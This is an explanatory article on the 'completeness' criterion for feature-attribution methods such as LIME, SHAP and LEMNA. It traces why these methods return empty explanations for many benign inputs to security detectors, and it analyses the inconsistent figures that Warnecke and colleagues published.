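# Completeness of Explanation Methods: Why Some Attribution Techniques Cannot Explain Some Inputs

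## What does it mean for an explanation method to be complete?

An attribution method assigns each feature of an input a number for its contribution to one prediction of a machine-learning model. For example, an Android malware detector receives an app as a long row of ones and zeros, which record such things as whether the app requests a certain permission or its code contains a certain network address, and classifies the app as malicious or benign. An analyst who has to act on that verdict will want to know which entries led to it, and an attribution method should list them. In the sense that matters for computer security, a method is complete if it supplies a usable list for every input the detector could receive, a requirement that several popular methods fail.

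Attribution is one kind of explanation. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) also count rules, examples and counterfactuals (descriptions of what would have to differ for the prediction to change) as explanations, and use "attribution" only for splitting a single prediction into contributions from each feature. Security papers mostly write "explanation method" when they mean an attribution method.

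For an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), the method returns a relevance vector r = (r₁, …, rₙ), with one number per feature. A positive value means that the feature counted towards the prediction, and a negative value means that it counted against it. Nobody reads the whole vector when there are thousands of features. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp et al., 2019) describes the typical case as an expert looking at the ten highest values.

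### Black-box and white-box methods

A black-box method only queries the model. It makes altered copies of the input, called perturbations, usually by setting some features to zero, and fits a simple regression to the model's outputs on them. This regression, called a local surrogate, imitates the model around one input, and its coefficients become the relevance values. LIME fits a weighted linear regression. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, changes the weights so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values, which in game theory divide a payoff among cooperating players. LEMNA, built for security data, fits a mixture of several linear models.

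A white-box method uses the model's weights or gradients. The simplest, called Gradients, takes the derivative of the output with respect to each feature. Integrated Gradients adds up these derivatives along a straight line from a baseline (a reference input, often all zeros) to the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, layer by layer, to the features. DeepLIFT works similarly, but uses differences from a reference input.

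White-box methods require access to the model's weights. The developer of a detector has them, but an outside auditor or a customer of a remote service usually doesn't. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) makes the same point about proprietary and obfuscated security models. So not everyone can avoid a weakness of black-box methods by switching to white-box ones.

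### Definition 4

Warnecke and colleagues ran six of these methods, all but DeepLIFT, on four neural networks that detect malware or find vulnerabilities in code. They judged the methods by six criteria, and completeness is one of the four they regard as specific to security. Under their Definition 4, a method is complete if it can produce a "non-degenerated" explanation for every possible input to the model's prediction function.

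This definition covers all possible inputs, not just those in a test set, so a single failure shows that a method is incomplete, but no finite number of successes can show that it is complete. The definition also refers to a particular prediction function. Strictly read, this means a method could be complete for one detector and incomplete for another. The paper's summary is looser and gives each method one mark across all four detectors, with Gradients, Integrated Gradients and LRP marked as complete and LIME, SHAP and LEMNA as incomplete.

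They make this a security criterion because, in security, someone may choose the inputs maliciously. If a method cannot process some corner case, an adversary may submit exactly that case, and the analyst gets a useless explanation where a useful one is most needed. An occasional failure is tolerable when explaining an image classifier to curious users, but an analyst who reviews suspicious files cannot choose which files arrive.

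The paper's example doesn't require an adversary, though. It uses a single app and Drebin+, a neural network detector with two hidden layers of 200 units each, trained on three quarters of a set of 129,013 Android apps. The team explained the detector's verdict on the app with both Gradients and SHAP. Gradients highlighted three features: the app declares a touchscreen, belongs to the launcher category (it can be started from the home screen), and requests internet permission. SHAP returned zero for every feature because the perturbations didn't change the predicted label, so the regression had no variation to fit.

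The table's caption labels this app FakeInstaller, a malware family that makes money by secretly sending text messages to premium numbers, but the running text describes the app as benign, as does the title of the same table in Warnecke's doctoral thesis, *Security Viewpoints on Explainable Machine Learning* (2024). The app is almost certainly benign. The team's explanation for the failure only makes sense for a benign app, and in their analysis of the whole dataset, they report the same three features as typical of several benign apps. The table also doesn't include the permission to send text messages, which they identify as a sign of malware for this detector.

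That later look at the dataset also shows how little Definition 4 requires. The touchscreen, the launcher category and the internet permission are common in malicious apps too, and Warnecke and colleagues conclude that the combination is an artifact of the data. The Gradients result is therefore poor evidence that the app is harmless, but decent evidence of what the network relies on. A developer can learn from it that the detector has a problem, which the row of zeros doesn't reveal.

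### What counts as degenerate

The 2019 paper never defines "non-degenerated", so the definition rests on a word that the reader has to fill in. Warnecke filled it in five years later, in the thesis: an explanation is degenerate if it comes from an ill-posed optimisation problem (one whose data do not pin down a meaningful solution) and the values are zero, not a number, or the same constant for all features. It seems useful to widen this slightly and to distinguish three cases:

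1. The explanation is missing. The method returns nothing, or returns entries that are not numbers.
2. The explanation is constant. Every feature has the same value, so the vector ranks nothing. Zeros throughout are the commonest form, and "empty explanation" is a good name for it.
3. The explanation is fitted to noise. The values differ from feature to feature and look like any other explanation, but they reflect accidents of the sampling and not the behaviour of the model.

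The thesis covers missing and constant vectors but not noise, so including noise needs an argument. Suppose a black-box method draws 500 perturbations of a benign app, the number the team used for LIME and LEMNA, and the detector labels two of them malicious. Each of the two lacks many features at once, so it is almost impossible to determine by regression which absence mattered. The regression will still produce coefficients, but another 500 draws would probably give the most weight to other features. The analyst learns about as little from these coefficients as from a row of zeros, and is worse off in one respect, because zeros are easy to recognize as a failure.

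The addition has no sharp cutoff. Two switched labels out of 500 carry very little information and 200 carry a lot, but the mathematics doesn't determine where between them an explanation stops being degenerate and becomes merely imprecise.

An explanation that gives every feature the same value can still be correct. Sarpong and Commey work through a model with two features whose output is their product, f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½, which is correct because neither feature raises the output above 0 without the other. Equal values therefore suggest that an explanation has failed but don't prove it, which is presumably why the thesis ties them to an ill-posed problem. On a detector with thousands of features, equal values are a clear sign of failure.

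### Other things called completeness

Outside security the word usually means something else, and the two meanings are close enough to cause real confusion. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced Integrated Gradients, use "completeness" for an arithmetic rule. The relevance values must add up to the model's output at the input x minus its output at the baseline x′:

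r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

This rule has several names: efficiency in work on Shapley values, summation-to-delta in work on DeepLIFT, and local accuracy in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP. "Sum property" is plainer and leaves the word "completeness" free for Definition 4.

A made-up detector with three features shows how far apart the two ideas are. Let its malware score be

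f(x) = 0.3 + 0.4x₁ + 0.3x₂ − 0.3x₃

where each feature is 1 if the app has it and 0 if not, and let the baseline be the app with no features, which scores 0.3. An app with the first two features scores 1.0. The difference to distribute is 0.7, and both Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values distribute it as (0.4, 0.3, 0), which is plainly the right answer for a model this simple.

An app with the second and third features scores 0.3, the same as the baseline, because the second feature raises the score by 0.3 and the third lowers it by 0.3. The correct vector is (0, 0.3, −0.3), which adds up to zero as required. But (0, 0, 0) also adds up to zero, so the sum property doesn't distinguish an explanation that shows two features cancelling out from one that assigns no effect to any feature.

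This matters for the Drebin+ example because SHAP has the sum property by construction. In Lundberg and Lee's formulation, the output equals a base value (the prediction one would make without knowing any feature) plus the sum of the relevance values. If the detector's output for the benign app equals the base value, relevance values that are all zero satisfy the equation, so a method can obey its own axioms and still produce an empty explanation.

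The implication also fails in the other direction. For the app with the first two features, Gradients would return the model's coefficients, (0.4, 0.3, −0.3), which add up to 0.4 instead of 0.7. This vector breaks the sum property but is not degenerate, since it gives the weight of every feature in the model.

The sum property also holds only relative to a baseline, which Definition 4 does not mention. In Sarpong and Commey's product example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the attribution from (½, ½) to (0, 1), and both vectors add up to the correct total. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) also cites earlier work in which linear attributions, even with the sum property, need not recover how the model behaves on its task.

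A third meaning comes from logic, where a proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement and sound if it cannot prove any false one. In *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) apply both terms to saliency maps, which are relevance vectors drawn as heat maps over an image. They treat a map as a proof that the model gives the image a certain label. To check the proof, they keep only the top-ranked pixels, grey out the rest, and average the model's probability for the label over different numbers of kept pixels. Let g be that average and p the probability on the full image. The method is α-complete for that image and label if g is at least α times p, and β-sound if g is at most p divided by β. The best value for both α and β is 1.

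One of their images shows why they use both completeness and soundness. The model gives it a probability of 0.67 for "desk" and 0.13 for "desktop computer". One method's map for "desk" reaches an average of 0.70, so its completeness is a perfect 1. The same method's map for "desktop computer" reaches 0.29, more than twice the model's probability, and its soundness drops to 0.44. The method can therefore produce a map that supports a label the model considers unlikely. Completeness here measures how fully the highlighted pixels restore the prediction, whereas Definition 4 requires only that there be an explanation worth checking.

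The meaning of "completeness" has changed even within security research. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) defines it as the percentage of traffic samples that have a valid explanation. An explanation is valid if altering its top features changes the predicted class.

### Stability and robustness

Two of the other security criteria are easily confused with completeness. Warnecke and colleagues call a method stable if its explanations do not vary between runs on the same input. LEMNA failed this on a PDF document, where some of the most relevant features of one run received very little relevance in the next. Instability of this sort may be a sign of values fitted to noise, but a method that returned zeros for the same app on every run would be perfectly stable and still incomplete. (Sarpong and Commey use "stability" differently,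 for the demand that similar inputs receive similar relevance vectors.)

An explanation method is robust if an attacker cannot decouple the relevance vector from the prediction by making small changes to the input. If a method is not robust, the analyst may see a full and plausible list of features that the attacker chose, even though the prediction is unchanged.

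## Why do LIME, SHAP and LEMNA fail on some inputs?

LIME, KernelSHAP and LEMNA all fit a regression to the model's predictions on perturbed versions of the input. If those predictions are all the same, there is no variation for the regression to attribute to the features. The details of each algorithm determine which inputs cause this failure and what the failed explanation looks like.

### LIME

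*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME as a way to explain any classifier. For an app with d features present, LIME describes each perturbation by a mask z = (z₁, …, z_d), where zᵢ is 1 if LIME keeps feature i and 0 if LIME deletes it. The mask has no entries for features the app lacks.

1. Draw N masks. For each one, pick at random how many features to keep, with every number equally likely, and then pick which ones.
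2. Turn each mask back into an input and query the model. The answer y may be the probability of a class or just a 1 or 0 for whether the model chose that class.
3. Weight each mask by its closeness to the original, π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. Find the intercept w₀ and coefficients w that minimise the weighted squared error, Σ π(z)(y − w₀ − w·z)².

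Ribeiro and colleagues keep the list short by first selecting K features with the lasso (a regression that penalizes every non-zero coefficient) and then running step 4 on only those K. They used 5,000 masks in a timing example. Warnecke and colleagues used 500, with cosine similarity as the weight and a lasso-type penalty added to the fit.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP keeps the regression and replaces the weights. If |z| is the number of features that a mask keeps, its weight is

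π(z) = (d − 1) / [C(d, |z|) · |z| · (d − |z|)]

where C(d, |z|) is the number of masks of that size. With ten features, a mask that keeps one feature or nine gets a weight of 0.1, and a mask that keeps five gets about 0.0014. The first kind of mask shows what a feature does almost alone, and the second what its removal does to an otherwise nearly intact app. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) points out that many weightings give recognisable coefficients, and that this particular one gives the Shapley values.

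The formula divides by zero for the mask that keeps nothing and the mask that keeps everything, so both get infinite weight. The regression therefore has to match the model exactly on both masks. Some implementations enforce this algebraically, and others replace the infinite weight with a very large number, such as the 10⁶ that *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) mentions. The two exact matches produce the sum property and change how the method fails.

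KernelSHAP is guaranteed to give exact Shapley values when its regression covers all 2^d masks. An app with 100 features has about 10³⁰ masks, so KernelSHAP samples them. Sarpong and Commey note that the resulting estimates have both bias and variance.

### LEMNA

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018), in *LEMNA*, argued that one straight line is a poor fit to the boundary that a deep network draws between classes, and that LIME ignores the dependence between neighbouring features, such as consecutive bytes of a program. They kept the random deletion of features and changed the regression to a weighted sum of K linear models,

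y = a₁(β₁·z + ε₁) + … + a_K(β_K·z + ε_K)

where the a's are mixing weights and the ε's are random noise. For each of the K models, the differences between adjacent coefficients may add up to at most S:

|β₂ − β₁| + |β₃ − β₂| + … + |β_d − β_{d−1}| ≤ S

This constraint is called the fused lasso. It pushes neighbouring coefficients towards equal values, so in a product review the method can pick out the phrase "not worth the price" rather than just the word "not".

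Because no formula gives the best mixture directly, LEMNA starts from a guess. It assigns each perturbation to one of the K models, refits each model to its perturbations, and repeats these two steps until the result converges. It then takes the model that best approximates the boundary near the input and ranks the features by that model's coefficients.

The fused lasso can flatten an explanation by itself, regardless of the labels. It limits the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring coefficients to at most S. Warnecke and colleagues set S to 10,000 for the two detectors with unordered features, which leaves the coefficients practically unconstrained. For the two that read sequences, they set it to 0.001, so no two coefficients in a model can differ by more than 0.001. One of these two, VulDeePecker, looks for vulnerabilities in code snippets of 50 tokens. If 50 coefficients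 add up to a score of 1, they average 0.02, and a spread of at most 0.001 leaves little room to rank the tokens. This is consistent with the team's finding that LEMNA gave high relevance to many of VulDeePecker's tokens, which they also attributed to the fused lasso.

### When every perturbation gets the same label

If the model outputs c for every mask, a regression with intercept c and all coefficients zero has no error, so no other regression can fit better. The weights don't matter, because they multiply errors that are all zero. This regression also satisfies KernelSHAP's requirement to match the model exactly when all features are present and when all are absent, since the model outputs c in both cases. In LEMNA, each of the K regressions can fit every perturbation perfectly, so the assignment of perturbations to regressions is arbitrary and LEMNA's added flexibility doesn't help.

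*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reaches the same conclusion theoretically. It studies the version of LIME that deletes words from a document and proves that LIME is linear in the model, meaning that the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. If a model outputs zero on every perturbed version of the document, its explanation must therefore be all zeros.

If an app has more features than there are perturbations, some nonzero coefficient vectors fit as perfectly as all zeros, because their contributions cancel out in every mask drawn. The data don't determine which vector is right. A penalty on the size of the coefficients makes the solver choose zeros, but a solver without one could return any of the nonzero vectors, which would look like an ordinary explanation.

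The result also depends on whether the linear model has an intercept, and both Ribeiro and colleagues and Guo and colleagues write theirs without one. If the model's constant answer is 0, zero coefficients still fit perfectly. If the answer is 1, as it would be for a benign app when 1 means "benign", the coefficients of the kept features would have to add up to 1 on every mask, however many features it keeps, which is impossible. When each mask keeps every feature with probability 1/2, unweighted least squares gives each of the d features a coefficient of 2/(d + 1), so each feature of an app with 99 features gets 0.02. The method fails for the same reason, but it returns equal nonzero coefficients instead of zeros.

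LIME's own quality check wouldn't catch the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the regression fits the perturbations and showing the figure to the user. With constant labels, the squared error of an empty explanation is exactly zero, the best possible score. (A measure that divides the error by the spread of the labels would come out as 0/0, which at least looks wrong.)

### A detector with two indicators

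A made-up detector shows which inputs produce constant labels. It flags an app as malicious if two indicators, x₁ and x₂, are both present, and it ignores everything else. In symbols, f(x) = x₁x₂.

The first case is an app that has both indicators and any number of other features, where each mask keeps each feature independently with probability 1/2. Both indicators survive in 1/4 of the masks, so 3/4 of the perturbations change class. Because the features are masked independently, the least-squares coefficient of a feature is its covariance with the label divided by its variance. For x₁, the covariance is 1/4 − 1/2 · 1/4 = 1/8 and the variance is 1/4, so the coefficient is 1/2. The coefficient for x₂ is the same. The other features have no covariance with the label, so their coefficients are zero. This explanation is correct and would make sense to an analyst.

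The size of the coefficients depends on the sampling, however. If each feature is kept with probability p, each indicator gets a coefficient of p. With p = 0.9, the masks stay close to the app and each coefficient is 0.9, but only 19% of the perturbations change class. In the original case, where p = 1/2, the regression also has an intercept of −1/4, so it predicts 3/4 for the complete app when the true answer is 1. Lundberg and Lee objected to this kind of mismatch in LIME, and KernelSHAP removes it by requiring exact matches. KernelSHAP also gives each indicator 1/2, but with an intercept of zero.

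A benign app with neither indicator gets an empty explanation. Deleting its features cannot create x₁ or x₂, so every perturbation is also benign. The same happens to an app that has x₁ but not x₂. The detector would flag this app if x₂ alone were added, but the app gets the same explanation as one with no suspicious features.

Deleting features can therefore remove evidence of malice but cannot add any. SHAP's missingness rule formalises part of this limit by requiring a value of zero for every feature that the input lacks. The app in this example is benign because it lacks x₁ and x₂, yet SHAP must give both features a value of zero. Ribeiro and colleagues concede a similar limit for images, noting that if a model calls sepia-toned pictures "retro", the presence or absence of image regions cannot explain why.

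Whether SHAP can switch absent features on depends on the background dataset that the user supplies. According to the SHAP package's documentation, a "missing" feature takes its value from that dataset, so "missing" means deleted only if the dataset is all zeros. A background of real apps could switch x₁ and x₂ on. Warnecke and colleagues say in one passage that SHAP works by "flipping" features, which would suggest that it switches absent features on as well, but their description of the algorithm and their account of why benign apps fail only have features set to zero.

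Unlike the toy detector, real detectors treat some features as evidence that an app is harmless, so deleting those features can change the classification from benign to malicious. Warnecke and colleagues found that this seldom happens, because many different features can make an app look benign and only a few make it look malicious. Suppose an app has one feature that suggests malice and 20 that suggest it is harmless, and the detector flags it only if the first feature and at most four of the 20 remain. If each feature has a 50% chance of being kept, the detector flags 0.3% of perturbations. The explanation can therefore be non-empty, but only if the random sample happens to include a flagged perturbation.

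### Sampling luck

If a share q of all possible perturbations falls in the opposite class, N independent draws miss that class entirely with probability (1 − q)^N. For 500 draws this gives:

| Opposite-class share | Expected number in 500 draws | Chance of missing all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 0.7% |
| 0.5% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 0.3% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 61% |

So one run on an app can produce an explanation while another run on the same app produces none. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns in general terms that users of LIME overlook the uncertainty in its regression fit. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weights made the method fairly robust to sampling noise, but weights only change the influence of labels in the sample, so they can't make up for a label that the sample missed.

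These methods can also fail on malicious apps, and failure becomes more likely as the evidence against an app becomes more redundant. Suppose a detector flags an app if any one of ten indicators is present, and a malicious app has all ten. A perturbed version is classified as benign only if it loses all ten. If each indicator is removed with probability 1/2, this happens in one of every 1,024 perturbations on average, so a sample of 500 contains no benign perturbation 61% of the time.

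The opposite-class share depends on the sampling rule as well as on the app, so it is only meaningful together with the rule that generated the perturbations. Ribeiro and colleagues make every mask size equally likely, which produces many more nearly empty masks than coin flips do. Under their rule, the app with ten indicators has a share of about 9% instead of 0.1%, and 500 draws are practically certain to include an opposite-class sample.

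KernelSHAP behaves differently when the sampling is unlucky because it always includes the mask that deletes every feature. For a flagged app, that mask is normally classified as benign, so the values must add up to 1 and cannot all be zero. But if every other mask in the sample is classified as malicious, nothing distinguishes the ten indicators from the other features, and the regression spreads the 1 roughly evenly. In an app with 100 features, each gets about 0.01, whereas the exact Shapley values would be 0.1 for each indicator and zero for the rest. The explanation is again constant, but not empty. When run on labels with an all-zero background, KernelSHAP should therefore return a full row of zeros only for apps that have the same label as the empty app, which in practice means benign ones.

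More draws reduce the risk. By default, the SHAP package queries the model 2,048 times plus twice the number of features. For the 135 features of Mimicus+, the PDF detector in Warnecke and colleagues' tests, this comes to 2,318. If the draws were independent, they would miss an outcome that makes up 0.1% of possible draws about 10% of the time.

Even when a few labels switch, the explanation may be fitted to noise. Suppose an app has 101 features and its label switches only when one particular feature is missing, together with some rare combination of others. Each switched perturbation also lacks about half of the other 100 features by chance. After two switched labels, about 25 irrelevant features have been missing both times and look as important as the real one. After five there are about three such features, and after ten there is probably none. LEMNA needs more data because it fits K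 sets of coefficients. With K = 3, as Warnecke and colleagues used, it must estimate 405 coefficients from 500 labels for a PDF document with all 135 features.

The theory of LIME gives little reassurance here. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derives explicit formulas for LIME's coefficients on tabular data, and proves that for a linear model they are proportional to the model's own coefficients and zero for features the model doesn't use. Similarly precise formulas exist for text. But both sets of results describe the limit of many perturbations, and 500 perturbations are too few when the share is 0.1%.

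### Labels and scores

So far the model's output has been a label. Most neural networks first compute a score, such as 0.02 for the probability of malware, and then compare it with a threshold. Running the regression on the scores instead of the labels keeps information that thresholding removes.

Give the two-indicator detector a score of

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(6 − 4x₁ − 4x₂))

and let it flag an app above 0.5. An app with neither indicator scores 0.002, an app with one scores 0.119, and an app with both scores 0.881, so all the labels stay as they were. But for the benign app with only x₁, deleting that feature now lowers the score from 0.119 to 0.002, and KernelSHAP gives it a value of 0.117. The analyst learns that this feature counts towards malware, which the labels hid completely. For the app with neither indicator, nothing changes. Its score doesn't depend on anything it contains, and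 the explanation is still empty.

When SHAP explains scores, its values can all be zero only if the output for the app equals the average output over the background, because the sum property makes the values add up to the difference between the two. For the Drebin+ app that Warnecke and colleagues could not explain with SHAP, the regression must therefore have received the same output for the app and the background, or outputs so close that the difference was lost in rounding. This would happen if the regression received hard labels, which the team mentions when explaining the failure, or if the network gave extremely confident scores for both inputs. Their paper uses the same symbol for the predicted label and the class score, so its formulas don't show which one the regression received.

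When rounding causes the failure, the SHAP package can remedy it by converting probabilities to log-odds before attributing them. If a malware probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, the probability increases by only 0.0009, but its log-odds increase by about 2.3.

Most of the encouraging theory on LIME is also about scores. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) showed that LIME's coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the gradient, although a bad choice of parameters can make LIME miss important features. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) found that for smooth models the coefficients resemble Integrated Gradients, summed over each image region. A label is constant except at the boundary between classes, where it jumps, so it is not smooth and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. It is more like models that split the input space into regions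 and give one answer in each. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that tabular LIME produces misleading artifacts for regression models of this kind.

### What penalties and feature selection set to zero

A lasso penalty can set every coefficient in an explanation to zero even when some perturbations change the label. The lasso usually minimises half the mean squared error plus α times the sum of the absolute coefficients. Every coefficient is zero if no feature's covariance with the label exceeds α. If each feature is masked with probability 1/2 and a share q of perturbations get the opposite label, that covariance is at most about q/2. A penalty of α = 0.01 therefore makes every coefficient zero for any input with q below about 2%, however many perturbations the method draws.

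Such a penalty would barely affect the flagged app with two indicators, shrinking its coefficients from 0.5 to 0.46. For the app with ten redundant indicators, it would shrink every coefficient to zero, because the covariances are only about 0.0005. Warnecke and colleagues used this type of penalty in LIME, so some of LIME's failures could in principle come from the penalty rather than the labels.

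Sources differ on whether SHAP is a lasso regression. Wei, Li and colleagues write both LIME and SHAP as lasso regressions in *XNIDS*, a system for explaining network intrusion detectors. But Lundberg and Lee's theorem requires a penalty of zero, because any other value would move the coefficients away from the Shapley values. The SHAP package uses a lasso to choose which features to keep, then corrects the shrinkage that the penalty causes.

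Since version 0.47.0, the SHAP package has kept only ten features by default. For an app with thousands of features, this setting makes all but ten values exactly zero, whether or not the method has failed. The ten remaining values must add up to the full difference in output. An analyst shouldn't conclude that the features with zero values had no influence on the detector.

The earlier default, "auto", chose the number of features by AIC, a statistical criterion that trades goodness of fit against the number of coefficients, whenever the sample covered less than a fifth of all possible masks. With more than a few dozen features, it always does. If AIC kept no features, every attribution would be zero, and the attributions could add up to the difference in output only if that difference were also zero. This is another conceivable source of the zeros in the Drebin+ example. A new experiment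 can easily rule it out by turning off the selection, for which the documentation of Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, a wrapper around the package, gives the setting as 0 or False.

### Quantitative Input Influence

Warnecke and colleagues left one more black-box method out of their experiments because it gives mostly zeros on binary data. Quantitative Input Influence (QII) takes one feature at a time, replaces its value with a random draw from that feature's distribution in the data, and measures how often the predicted class changes:

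rᵢ = P(f(x with feature i redrawn) ≠ f(x))

A binary feature has only one other value, and switching to it either changes the class or doesn't, so Warnecke and colleagues reduce the formula to 1 or 0. (Strictly, the 1 should be the probability that the redraw differs from the current value, but this doesn't affect which features get zero.) In a detector with thousands of inputs, very few features can change the class alone, so nearly all features receive zero.

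QII fails on different inputs from the deletion methods because it can switch features on, as the two-indicator detector shows. Each pair of numbers gives the values for x₁ and x₂. The share uses coin-flip masks, and the Shapley values use an all-zero baseline.

| Indicators in the app | Opposite-class share | Shapley values from labels | Shapley values from scores | QII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 75% | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.44, 0.44 | 1, 1 |
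| only x₁ | 0% | 0, 0 | 0.117, 0 | 0, 1 |
| neither | 0% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

For the app with only x₁, QII identifies x₂ as the missing feature that would have made the app malicious, which no deletion method can do. But QII gives an empty explanation for the blatantly malicious app with ten redundant indicators, because removing any one of them leaves nine, which are still enough to classify the app as malicious.

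QII also has a version for sets of features, which handles redundancy if the sets are large enough. Warnecke and colleagues say that this version doesn't solve the problem for their detectors, and rare indicators may be the reason. If x₁ and x₂ each occur in 2% of apps and the method draws them independently, redrawing every feature in a benign app switches both on only 0.04% of the time. There is an 82% chance that this never happens in 500 redraws.

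## How often did they fail in malware and vulnerability detectors?

Warnecke and colleagues estimated that LIME, SHAP and LEMNA cannot properly explain about two thirds of the apps in one Android dataset, just under half of those in another, one in seven PDF documents and one in fourteen code snippets. Nearly all of these inputs were harmless. They based these estimates on how many perturbations switched the label, not on inspecting explanations, and some of the published numbers contradict each other.

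### The four detectors

The team rebuilt four published neural networks, which between them cover the three network types most common in security.

Drebin+, the Android detector from the benign app example, follows a design that Grosse and colleagues described in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016). It represents each app as a row of 545,333 ones and zeros, nearly all zeros. *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions* (2018) reports an average of 48 features per app. Of the 129,013 apps, 5,560 are malicious.

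Mimicus+, the PDF detector, also has two hidden layers of 200 units. Its 135 features are properties such as the number of fonts or JavaScript elements, each reduced to a 1 or a 0. The dataset has 5,000 benign and 5,000 malicious documents.

DAMD also detects Android malware, but its input is an app's raw bytecode (the low-level instructions that the phone executes) instead of a list of features. It is a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the instruction sequence to detect patterns. The longest apps have more than 530,000 instructions. The dataset, from the Malware Genome Project, contains 863 benign and 1,260 malicious apps.

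VulDeePecker checks C and C++ code with a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one element at a time and carries information forward. It cuts or pads every snippet to 50 tokens and replaces names the programmer chose with generic placeholders. The dataset has 39,757 snippets, of which 10,444 are vulnerable.

The team trained the first three networks on 75% of the data and VulDeePecker on 80%. On the remaining data, accuracy was 98.0% for Drebin+, 99.4% for Mimicus+, 94.9% for DAMD and 90.8% for VulDeePecker, similar to the results in the original publications.

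### Counting switched labels

The team used 500 perturbations per input, the same number as for LIME and LEMNA. They counted an input as incomplete if fewer than 25 of these (5%) were assigned to the opposite class.

In his thesis, Warnecke describes a share of about 50% as the ideal, and says that in the team's experiments 5% could "sometimes be sufficient" for a non-degenerate explanation. So the threshold is a rule of thumb. Neither the paper nor the thesis reports an experiment on how the quality of explanations changes with the share, although both plot how many inputs would pass at every other threshold. These were the results at 5%:

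| Detector | Benign or non-vulnerable inputs that pass | Malicious or vulnerable inputs that pass | Incomplete overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 24.2% | 97.1% | 66.3% |
| Mimicus+ | 73.5% | 98.9% | 14.2% |
| DAMD | 5.9% | 94.8% | 44.9% |
| VulDeePecker | 90.5% | 99.8% | 7.1% |

Failure rates differ much more between benign and malicious inputs than between any two detectors on malicious inputs. For Drebin+, explanations fail for 75.8% of benign apps but only 2.9% of malicious ones.

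The team also gives an average of 33.15% incomplete, which isn't very informative because it weights the 2,123 apps of DAMD the same as the 129,013 of Drebin+. The printed percentages imply that about half of all inputs are incomplete when pooled across the datasets.

### Why the detectors differ

Most benign Drebin+ apps fail because they have too few malicious features, as described earlier. About a quarter pass, presumably because they contain something suspicious that their other features outweigh.

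DAMD is worse because malicious behaviour there is a specific sequence of instructions, which Warnecke considers extremely unlikely to arise from random changes. The shortest program in the dataset is eight bytes long, so there are only 256 ways to choose which bytes to set to zero, and the network classifies every result as benign. Drawing more perturbations can't help with an input like that. Malicious apps rarely have this problem, since deleting part of the malicious sequence is enough to break it.

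The team doesn't explain why benign PDF documents do so much better than benign apps, but their list of the most important features for Mimicus+ suggests an answer. The font-count feature is present in 98.4% of benign documents and only 20.8% of malicious ones, and one of the title features is present in 68.6% of benign documents and 4.8% of malicious ones. Deleting both can therefore make a document look suspicious. But JavaScript appears in 88% of malicious documents and 6% of benign ones, so removing it makes a malicious document look more harmless. Deletion can thus supply evidence for either class, which it seldom does for Android apps.

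Perturbing VulDeePecker's code snippets easily switches their labels in both directions, which may reflect poorly on the detector. Warnecke and colleagues found that many semicolons, brackets and equality signs were relevant to the network's predictions, and suspected it had overfitted its training data. If punctuation can sway a prediction, deleting random punctuation will often reverse it. A network that labelled every perturbation at random would pass the test on practically every input, even though there would be nothing in its predictions to explain.

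### Why the published numbers disagree

The version of the paper published in 2020 gives three figures for the share of benign Drebin+ apps that pass: 31% in the main text, 32.6% in the appendix text, and 24.2% in the appendix table. The appendix text and table also differ on the share for benign DAMD apps (2.8% in the text, 5.9% in the table) and on the average incompleteness (29% in the text, 33.15% in the table).

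Most of this confusion comes from the first version of the paper, *Don't Paint It Black* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019), which required only 20 switched labels out of 500, or 4%. At that threshold, it reported 32.6% for benign Drebin+ apps, 2.8% for benign DAMD apps and an average incompleteness of 29.2%. The team evidently replaced the table later but left the old sentences in place. Warnecke's thesis reprints the newer table and corrects the sentences to 24.2%, 5.9% and 33%, but it keeps the stray 31%.

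The stricter threshold can't explain every change between the versions. It should let fewer inputs pass, yet the share of benign DAMD apps that pass rose from 2.8% to 5.9%, and the share of vulnerable code snippets from 95.8% to 99.8%. Something else must have changed too, perhaps because the team retrained the networks or drew the perturbations differently. Overall incompleteness for Mimicus+ rose from 6.1% to 14.2%. One can't tell how much of that increase came from the threshold, but it is a reason not to take the decimals seriously.

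The overall figures have a problem of their own. They ought to follow from the two pass rates and the class sizes. If b is the benign share of the dataset and s₀ and s₁ are the pass rates of benign and malicious inputs, then

incomplete = b(1 − s₀) + (1 − b)(1 − s₁)

For Drebin+, b is 123,453/129,013, or 95.7%, and the formula gives 0.957 × 75.8% + 0.043 × 2.9% = 72.7%, not the printed 66.3%. The other three detectors come out closer:

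| Detector | Benign share of the dataset | Incomplete, as printed | Incomplete, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin+ | 95.7% | 66.3% | 72.7% |
| Mimicus+ | 50.0% | 14.2% | 13.8% |
| DAMD | 40.7% | 44.9% | 41.3% |
| VulDeePecker | 73.7% | 7.1% | 7.1% |

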